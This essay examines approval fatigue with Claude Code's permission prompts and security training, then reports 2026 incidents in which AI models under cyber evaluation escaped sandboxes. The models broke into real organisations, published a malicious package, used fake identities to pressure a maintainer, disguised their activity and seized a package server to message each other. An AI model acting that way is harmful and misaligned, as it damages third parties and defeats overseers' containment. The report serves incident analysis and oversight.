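Users of AI coding agents often face a similar choice dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, which in effect put the user in charge of a boundary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users accepted 93% of the requests. By August 2026 this had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

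Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of requests deserved approval, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. But people have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, since they may want the program built differently.

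A controlled test gives better evidence because the right answer was known. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them a coding task with Claude Code. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

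The fall is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the problem, since even the fresh testers let through about five in six dangerous commands. They may have arrived with a habit of approving commands, and they may not have cared much because they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make an automatic checker the default, and the checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Developers working on their own projects are probably more careful, but even if they caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

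By Anthropic's figures, 62% of users have at some point turned off Claude Code's permission checks or told it not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so about twice as often, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Interrupting the agent instead of approving each action may be a reasonable way to supervise it, as long as the user notices a mistake before it does damage.

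Anthropic's other remedy was to have Claude Code ask for permission less often. It added a sandbox in which Claude Code can read files and change those in its project folder without asking, but can't use the network by default. This cut permission requests by 84%. In terms of the compliance budget, the sandbox leaves users more attention for requests that would cross the boundary. It is less clear whether they give those requests that attention, since the 97% approval rate dates from after the sandbox became available.

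Sandboxes also take effort to maintain. Anthropic calls them safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A developer whose agent can't download a component can either spend the afternoon fixing the configuration or switch the sandbox off. People who run AI tests also have to decide how much access a model needs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, allowed internet access in one of its 2026 tests, for example.

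### Careless people or badly designed work

After a breach, managers often blame an individual's carelessness, as TSMC's chief executive did when he attributed the 2018 virus outbreak entirely to a failure to follow protocol. If carelessness or ignorance is the main cause, rule-breakers should differ from their colleagues, and training should improve their behaviour. If badly designed work is the main cause, most people will break a rule when following it is too much trouble, so training should make little difference but a quicker approved route should help a lot.

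The interviews mostly support the second explanation. All 118 employees in a 2014 study by Kirlappos and colleagues understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Nineteen said they had behaved securely because it took little effort or was part of something else they had to do. One of them was about to move to an office without fixed desks, where nobody would be able to leave papers out overnight. People like this follow some rules and break others, which is hard to explain by sorting staff into careful and careless. Still, none of these studies measured whether people used fewer personal drives after an approved route was made faster, which would be a much better test.

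Badly designed work does not explain the Illinois experiment, though, because the finders had no deadline and no slow procedure to avoid. They plugged in the drives because they were kind or curious and didn't appreciate the danger. The energy company's staff also rarely thought about malware, and Adams and Sasse listed a poor understanding of threats among the reasons for getting around password rules. It is unfair to call many of these people careless, but they did lack knowledge that training could in principle supply.

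### Whether training changes behaviour

The best evidence on training concerns phishing, where an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click a link or give away a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare provider. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, then sent its staff ten different simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. Employees in the training groups who clicked a link immediately saw a page about avoiding phishing, while those in the control group who did saw an ordinary error message.

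The training lowered the average failure rate by only 2%, so UC San Diego's headline, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, is slightly too strong. The content of the email mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others more than 30%. Over half of the employees clicked on at least one link during the study, so the failures did not come from a small careless group.

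Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course were no less likely to click than those who had taken it longer ago. This part of the study was not randomised, but a strong effect that faded over the year should have shown up.

The results were poor partly because people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing link, but they may have been more careful to begin with, since finishing was optional. Making everyone finish it would also use up more of the compliance budget.

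Earlier research was more favourable to training. Ho and colleagues review laboratory studies in which people got better at spotting phishing after training, and a study of 7,089 Korean organisations that linked more training time with fewer security incidents. But most of the workplace studies lacked a proper control group, so the later emails may have been easier to spot. In several laboratory studies, people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their starting level within four or five months.

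Two large randomised trials are less encouraging. One, with 14,000 employees over 15 months, found that those who received training after clicking did worse afterwards than those who received none. The same research team later found a small benefit in a smaller trial, but emails that only warned staff about the consequences of failing again worked just as well. This suggests that training helps mainly as a reminder. If so, a notice beside a controller's USB port might work as well as an annual course, and would cost almost nothing.

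These trials can't show how well training would work at an isolated plant. A phishing test measures whether people notice a trick, but the engineer with a personal drive knows what the drive is and usually knows the rule, so more practice at spotting deception is unlikely to help. A short explanation that drives can carry malware in, as well as secrets out, might help more, because the energy company's employees seem not to have known this. It would probably help most where the approved route is already quick.

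Some people who run training programmes have reached a similar view. *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (2024), a study of security awareness managers, describes one who had realised that messages to staff could not fix a broken process. "We now try and understand why it's happening," the manager said. Another, asked about the burden security puts on employees, answered, "I don't really care." At the energy company, a manager who asked why staff used their own drives would have learned that some of the encrypted drives were too small, and could have bought bigger ones.

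## AI tests left connected to the internet

During 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems while taking security tests. The testing firm Irregular had built the tests, and the models had internet access that they were not supposed to have. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access, and models used it to target real people. In all these cases the testers were unwitting insiders, and no outside attacker took part.

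### Why testers switch the safeguards off

AI developers run cyber evaluations before releasing a model, to judge how much it could help a criminal and what protection it needs. The usual format is a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester describes a fictional scenario, hides secret information (the flag) on another machine in a simulated network, and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. Each attempt by a model is called a run.

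Models on general release usually come with classifiers, separate programs that block anything resembling an attack. A cyber evaluation run with classifiers on would show very little about what the model can do. When Anthropic later tried its classifiers on transcripts from the Irregular tests, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), apparently because the instructions describe a hacking exercise. OpenAI also runs these tests without classifiers, to estimate the most its models can do.

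The models in Anthropic's tests still had safety training to influence their behavior, but no separate program to stop an attack, so the test environment had to contain them. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this kind of testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A forgotten internet connection would matter much less for a publicly released model, because its classifiers would probably end the session.

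### Anthropic's six runs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and by 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six runs. It had already stopped all its cyber evaluations. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered, and it published its findings on 30 July.

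In every case, Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But Irregular's machines were online, and Anthropic says neither company knew. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

None of the three organisations had noticed the break-ins, the earliest of which happened in April. Claude had used basic methods, so a non-expert could have spotted the attacks. Testers evidently can't rely on victims to tell them that a sandbox is open to the internet.

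The most damaging incident, by Anthropic's first assessment, involved four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The model could not find the flag on its assigned target, a fictional company. It came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked it, obtaining login details and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, it also deleted a user's account.

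Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic later replayed the main transcript and questioned the model at various points. The model identified the company as real in 89% of its answers, but claimed in 75% that it had permission to be there. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

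### A package that reached a security company

The second incident involved Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model. It wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get their components. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it had access to must be simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, and it never revised that conclusion.

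PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which automatically install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its login details while running the package, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. The model had no prior information about the company and misidentified the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

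The security company was not part of the test, but its own isolation failed in a familiar way. Its sandbox had to let in new packages because its purpose was to examine them. Anthropic thinks the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The sandbox also contained login details that worked outside it. The hackers who infected South Korea's military in 2016 also got in through equipment meant to catch malware.

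### The model that stopped and the model that tried to quit

In the third incident, Anthropic was testing an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model then searched elsewhere, found the internet and reasoned at length about whether it was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

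This was the best response of the three, but it was probably partly luck. When Anthropic restarted the model repeatedly from just before that decision, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. In the other replays, it might have stopped later, since it would have had many more chances, or carried on indefinitely. Anthropic says it does not know which is more likely.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its automated search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable during a test. The model tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software. The model also got into an outside organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information. In its reasoning, the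 model nearly always treated the machine as part of the exercise, and it never considered whether it had permission.

That brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found nothing else as serious.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model, which had also been told it was offline, attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. The model found and used login details for the site. Irregular had identified no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was unfinished.

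Meta's case involved an unreleased model, Muse Spark 1.1. During a test in early July, the model obtained information from an outside website and changed the site's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also questioned Meta's own containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. These questions are fair, because a developer that gives an outside firm an unreleased model without its usual protections is choosing to depend on that firm's settings.

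Google's case came out last. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, again in a test where the fictional company shared its name with a real one. The model stopped when it identified the companies as real, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it retrieved no information. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google had known about them since late July but felt they did not require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

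Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the four announcements, which were spread over seven weeks and looked like separate escapes, stemmed mostly from one problem at one supplier. They are therefore better evidence of how AI companies manage suppliers than of what their models can do. That seems largely right, but the article places all the incidents in May, whereas Anthropic's began in January and Meta's happened in July. The weakness seems to have lasted about six months, in tests for four of the world's best-resourced AI developers, before anyone found it.

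### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* concentrates on a test meant to measure whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name. They usually check that such names don't belong to anyone, but this time they missed a little-known website that used the name. The instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target, and most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful of runs the model targeted the real site.

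The incidents all involved tests that were connected to the internet. The name explains why several developers' models attacked the same site, but not why they could reach it, and it can't explain all of Anthropic's incidents. Irregular says that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, and the package on PyPI had nothing to do with a company's name.

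The reason the connection was open is less clear. Anthropic has called it both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. According to Sabin, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically had internet access. If so, Irregular's staff may have thought an open connection was normal while Anthropic was telling its model that there wasn't one. Inspecting the settings can reveal a misconfiguration, but only if the two companies have agreed on what the settings should be. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, too, staff in one department had a warning that staff in another needed.

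Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a simpler account at a Bloomberg event in London on 3 November 2026. According to EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, he said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected this the same day. He also mentioned time pressure. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which involves at least thousands of simulations. Staff at an energy company gave a similar reason for using their own USB drives. But if Irregular could fix the controls in less than a day, checking the connection beforehand would probably have taken even less time.

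Outside specialists were unimpressed. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models offline a matter of "basic control measures". The article also reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, was more critical of the developers. She was "taken aback" that they had taken so long to detect the behaviour and had not been monitoring the models in real time, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026).

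Irregular replies that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are already full of attacks. That difficulty is a reasonable defense if the monitor has to decide whether an attack is aimed at the right machine. But when a test is meant to be offline, the operator only needs to notice that data is leaving, whatever the data contains. Anthropic accepts that checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

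Irregular was also slow to say how far the problem extended. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company declined to tell a reporter whether other clients had been affected. The public learned of Google's involvement six weeks later. Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July, so it may have been respecting its customers' confidentiality. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* points out that even Irregular's later account gives few details of the repairs. Customers may know more, but outsiders have to rely on Irregular's statement that it has fixed the problem.

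### A connection AISI left open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs of seven models on two simulated networks. Staff deliberately let the models use the internet so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have.

In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The model also sent messages and files to other people, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases people's vigilance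 narrowly prevented it.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found the problem in three days, compared with months at Irregular, even though its monitoring was general and not designed to watch tests as they ran. AISI then also reviewed its past tests, and soon scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

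AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models. That was probably reasonable at the time, but the models became much more capable, and AISI admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Inspecting the settings would not have helped, because they were as the staff intended. The same problem develops more slowly at isolated plants when operators keep relying on an old exception to the rules.

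The instructions had flaws too. OpenAI reports that they listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how the models could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks encourage models to break rules, but it doesn't attribute all of the rule-breaking to the mistake, because Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

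Some outsiders defended the experiment. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called it "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. AISI's job is to warn the government about what a criminal could do with a model, and a test without internet access may underestimate that.

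In its August report, AISI could not yet say when the model understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI said its analysis so far gave a mixed picture. In September, Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts as well.

### Why the figures are not comparable rates

Anthropic's review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The two figures count different things, so they don't show that models misbehaved nearly 2,000 times as often at AISI.

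| | Anthropic's July review | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | 141,006 | 122 |
| Models | Claude models only | Seven, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in an unknown number of runs | Open on purpose |
| What the models knew | In the affected runs, the prompt told them they were offline | The prompt gave no rules for using the internet |
| What counted | Break-ins at real organisations | Any action outside the test's limits, even if it failed |
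| Runs with an incident | 6 | 10 |

The biggest difference is in the runs examined. A model can't attack anyone on the internet from a sealed environment, so Anthropic's rate should be a share of the runs that had a working connection. Anthropic has not published how many did. It searched runs in which it thought access was possible, and most of its cyber evaluations are offline. If only 1,000 of the runs had been online, for example, the rate would have been one in 167.

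AISI also counted a wider range of actions than Anthropic did. The 19 actions it counted included registering accounts with outside services and setting up a server that never worked. Anthropic counted only cases in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems. By that standard, AISI's figure might be close to zero, since AISI reports that the attempts failed.

AISI's runs were also not independent of one another. One model left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later models found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's model had left behind. One run that went wrong could therefore make later runs more likely to go wrong. AISI says the 19 cases clustered into a few connected behaviours.

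The rates behind AISI's average also differed widely between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. Anthropic's figure covers a variety of tests and models, so runs of Mythos 5 may make up only a small part of it.

Adding the January incident to Anthropic's figure would not make it more accurate, because that run came from a set of transcripts the July review missed. Irregular's figure of fewer than one in 10,000 has a different basis, "advanced simulations", and Irregular hasn't said how many of those it ran.

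The figures are more useful for deciding how to look for such incidents. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six bad runs, so occasional spot checks would almost certainly have missed them. At AISI, a small pilot might have been enough. If Mythos 5 misbehaved in one run in five and the runs were independent, closely watching ten runs would have revealed the problem about 90% of the time. The runs were not fully independent, so the true chance was probably lower, but a pilot would still have been worth doing.

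### Operator error or model conduct

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's values. (The harness is the software that runs the test.) In September it partly revised this view, saying that Claude had shown biased reasoning, by explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness, by taking harmful actions to complete its task. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended.

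That last point supports blaming the operators, who also gave the models false information and, in two of the four incidents, left them with a target that no longer worked. Models often behaved better when someone corrected these mistakes. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model engaged with the real site about 69% of the time. When the researchers added a notice saying that access was not permitted, this fell to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site without changing anything. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. When the research model could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

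For Mythos 5, though, much of the evidence points to the model's own behavior as a cause. Anthropic showed each clue from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the clues to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly treated only about 1% of them that way. In another experiment, the researchers made the internet look more obviously real just before the model committed to publishing its package. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it was about as likely to go ahead as before. An explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet did stop the original plan, but in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

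Comparing models in the same situation is more informative because the operator's mistakes are the same for all of them. When the incident was replayed from the point where Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while two other Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, held back every time. In a simulated test with the same kind of flaw, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The replays covered only one step, and in a different incident Opus 5 did worse than the model originally involved. The simulated test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that called it a simulation was correct. Even so, the gap between models is too wide to attribute to the environment alone.

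AISI's incident adds to the case against Mythos 5, because AISI had not told the model that it was offline. AISI reports that when a maintainer publicly challenged the model's code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. That looks more like deliberate deception than an innocent mistake. But a model that thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise might have done the same, and AISI had not established what Mythos 5 believed.

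Anthropic had reasons to prefer its first explanation, which put much of the blame on a supplier's settings. It reached that explanation quickly, relying heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs, and now says this evidence did not justify such strong claims. The revised explanation reflects worse on Anthropic's own product, which makes it more believable. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to the transcripts and its staff for a separate investigation.

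Operator error better explains the incidents in Irregular's tests, because closing the connection would have prevented all of them, whichever model was used, while a better-behaved model would have prevented only some. In AISI's case, operator error and model behavior are more evenly balanced as explanations. AISI wanted its models to have internet access, so it relied more on their conduct, but it also had few other protections. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents involved different failures but had one in common: "You just don't test without monitoring."

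Anthropic thinks its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably also contributed to the model's behaviour, and now considers that choice a mistake. It had trained two versions, one of which was given some impossible tasks and rewarded for accepting failure instead of getting around the obstacle. Anthropic suspected that these tasks were making the model lazy, and its employees found the version trained without them much more usable, so it released that one.

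## The software package service in OpenAI's sandbox

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they got out of their sandbox by using flaws in an internal package service. The test machines had no direct internet access, but OpenAI had deliberately let them reach this service and had tried to guard that opening. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the preceding six weeks.

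### A convenience that was also part of the boundary

The models were taking ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation with 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI supplied the software components through its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's commercial package service, which fetched them from public registries on the internet. OpenAI explained in its technical report of 26 August that this arrangement was meant to allow necessary installations while reducing direct outside access and improving reliability. For example, a stored copy of a component stays available when a public registry goes down.

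The service was a convenience for the researchers, but it was also part of the boundary because it had its own internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this connection as being for "the limited purpose of downloading and installing packages". The test machines were therefore indirectly connected to the internet, like the industrial equipment that Sean McGurk's assessors kept finding linked to office networks. The test machines were isolated only as long as the service did nothing for them except deliver packages.

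Programmers use package services to share components with colleagues, whom they generally trust, and the services were not really built to keep users separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that Artifactory does not isolate the activity of different users. That hardly matters in an ordinary software company, but the tests in OpenAI's sandbox were supposed to run separately from one another, and they all used the same service.

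Many of the workloads (separate training or testing jobs) also used the same credential to log in to the package service. OpenAI chose this design but has not explained why. Presumably it was easier than issuing and tracking a separate login for every job. A shared login doesn't show which job took a given action, and staff can't cancel it for one job without cutting off the others. OpenAI listed poor visibility of who was doing what on the network among the risks its controls were supposed to address, so the shared credential worked against one of the company's aims.

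In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated", which was partly justified. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and its network controls worked at least once during the incident. On 9 July they blocked a model's attempt to connect directly to the internet, so the model went through the package service instead. JFrog did not know about the flaws either, so OpenAI had no patch to install. The sandbox was much better than the ones at Irregular, where the connection was open.

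OpenAI was giving a hacking test to its most capable models, with their usual safeguards off, and relying on the package service to have no weakness that the models could find. A service that is safe enough for a company's programmers may not be safe enough for such a test. Woodward, an outside expert quoted by Scientific American, said that letting the model get as far as it did was "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

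### The warnings of May and June

OpenAI's investigators later established that models had first reached the internet through the service on 26 May, during training. At around the same time, an internal team noticed some instances of internet access that broke the rules. It also saw a model break them by using the service to exchange messages with others.

OpenAI has not said what the team did next. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company "knew in late May" that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet, but OpenAI has said only that one team observed the access. The team may not have known how the models got it. Some workloads were allowed to browse the web through a separate, controlled service, and the rules varied between workloads, so internet access was not always a sign that something was wrong. Someone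 might easily have taken it for a mistake in the settings.

The second, clearer warning came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose models were exchanging messages through the package service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

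OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Possible reasons are that a hacking test is bound to set off security alarms, that the activity could, as far as the responders knew, have been confined to OpenAI's own network, and that stopping a large run wastes expensive computing time. But the responders had already traced this alarm to the test and seen that its models were using the package service for something other than packages, which no ExploitGym task required.

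Stopping that run alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because the models that attacked it belonged to runs that began on 7 July or later. Inspecting the service more closely might have prevented the attack. Models had gained administrator control of the service on 26 June, the day before the alert, and had created new administrator accounts. Anyone who checked the list of accounts on 27 June would have had a good chance of seeing them. Instead, the models kept control for another eight days.

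### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the models used the package service so heavily that it crashed. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found the unauthorised accounts and other evidence that someone or something had taken over the service. They took it offline, saved its contents for investigation and cancelled the models' credentials.

They had a rebuilt version running less than six hours after opening the incident. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the parts of the service that it knew to be vulnerable and restricted what models could ask it to do. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. (A graphic in OpenAI's summary lists the rebuild under 8 July, but the technical report gives the time to the minute.)

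Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed that it had fixed the problem. It had some grounds for this belief, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed on 6 July. But just after midnight Universal Time on 8 July, a model loaded a public web page despite the repairs.

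The repairs fixed the weaknesses that OpenAI had found, but the test machines could still reach a server that could reach the internet, so one more unknown flaw in the same product was enough to defeat them. After the Slammer worm, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant changed how its networks were connected, adding a firewall between the plant and the corporate network. OpenAI could have kept the tests paused until it had made a comparable change, or given the machines a fixed collection of packages on a server with no outside connection. Either would have delayed the research, and a fixed collection would also have inconvenienced anyone whose test needed a package that was not in it.

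### How OpenAI learned that its models were responsible

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models ran their own code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation. The models took full control of at least one of the servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the models accessed was five datasets, all apparently related to this kind of test.

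Both companies at first thought the models were trying to steal the answers. After reading the models' reasoning, METR concluded that the models could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected to fail if the scorer detected that they had cheated. OpenAI has since said that its version of the scorer did not check for cheating.

Unlike the organisations that Claude entered during Irregular's tests, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. It closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and told the police, and on 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but did not know whose system it was. Something besides Hugging Face's defences may have helped limit the attack, since METR found that many of the models' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could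 not determine.

OpenAI read the disclosure and got in touch on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. At about noon Universal Time on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about the package service, where models had again gained administrator control. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the models had read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

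On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had saved, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them after the break-in to its own systems. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server while investigating. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

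That first announcement said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI's later report acknowledges that nothing then linked the activity to Hugging Face. The connection came from a conversation with the victim, nine days after the break-in began. The announcement also omitted the warnings of May and June and the takeover of the service, which responders had found on 5 July.

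OpenAI began stopping the runs nearly 12 days after its models regained internet access, whereas AISI had noticed its own problem in three days. OpenAI had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that the monitoring it has now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, though OpenAI made it after studying what to look for. Someone also has to respond to an alert by stopping the test, and the alert on 27 June had not led anyone to do so.

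### Why the signs looked like separate faults

Staff responded to each sign as they would to a technical fault. They restored the service when it crashed, and when they found a flaw, they blocked it and told the manufacturer. If a human intruder had taken over the server, staff would also have wanted to know who it was, where else the intruder had been and how to keep them out. Here the source was a test that OpenAI itself was running, and two days later OpenAI was running such tests again.

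OpenAI's explanation is that the message exchange and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. But security responders had seen the exchange on 27 June, eight days before the incident of 5 July, and had connected it to an ExploitGym run. Another team had seen something similar in May.

The company adds that the behaviour of AI agents can take new forms that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This is a fair description of models passing messages to one another, but it fits the events of 5 July much less well, because OpenAI itself described what the responders found as an "administrator-level compromise", which is a traditional security incident. It seems that nobody was required to ask, before the tests restarted, whether the sandbox could still hold the models that had just taken over part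 of it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge the staff too harshly, because everyone now knows which alerts mattered. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its responders handled that summer, or how many were harmless. If they saw 50 alerts a week from hacking tests and 49 were harmless, letting a run continue would have been a normal decision. The main alerts also came at weekends, on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July (the day after Independence Day) and Sunday 19 July. OpenAI has not said whether this affected who was available or how long they had to think. Hugging Face, whose intrusion also took place over a weekend, has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

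On the same day, OpenAI published a technical report stating that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and a summary stating that they "should have". The summary's wording is closer to an admission of fault, and the record supports it, at least for 27 June and 5 July. The on-call staff fit the definition of an unwitting insider, which covers inaction as well as action. The people who approved the restart also fit it, although they had much less reason than the staff at Irregular to think that the machines were simply online.

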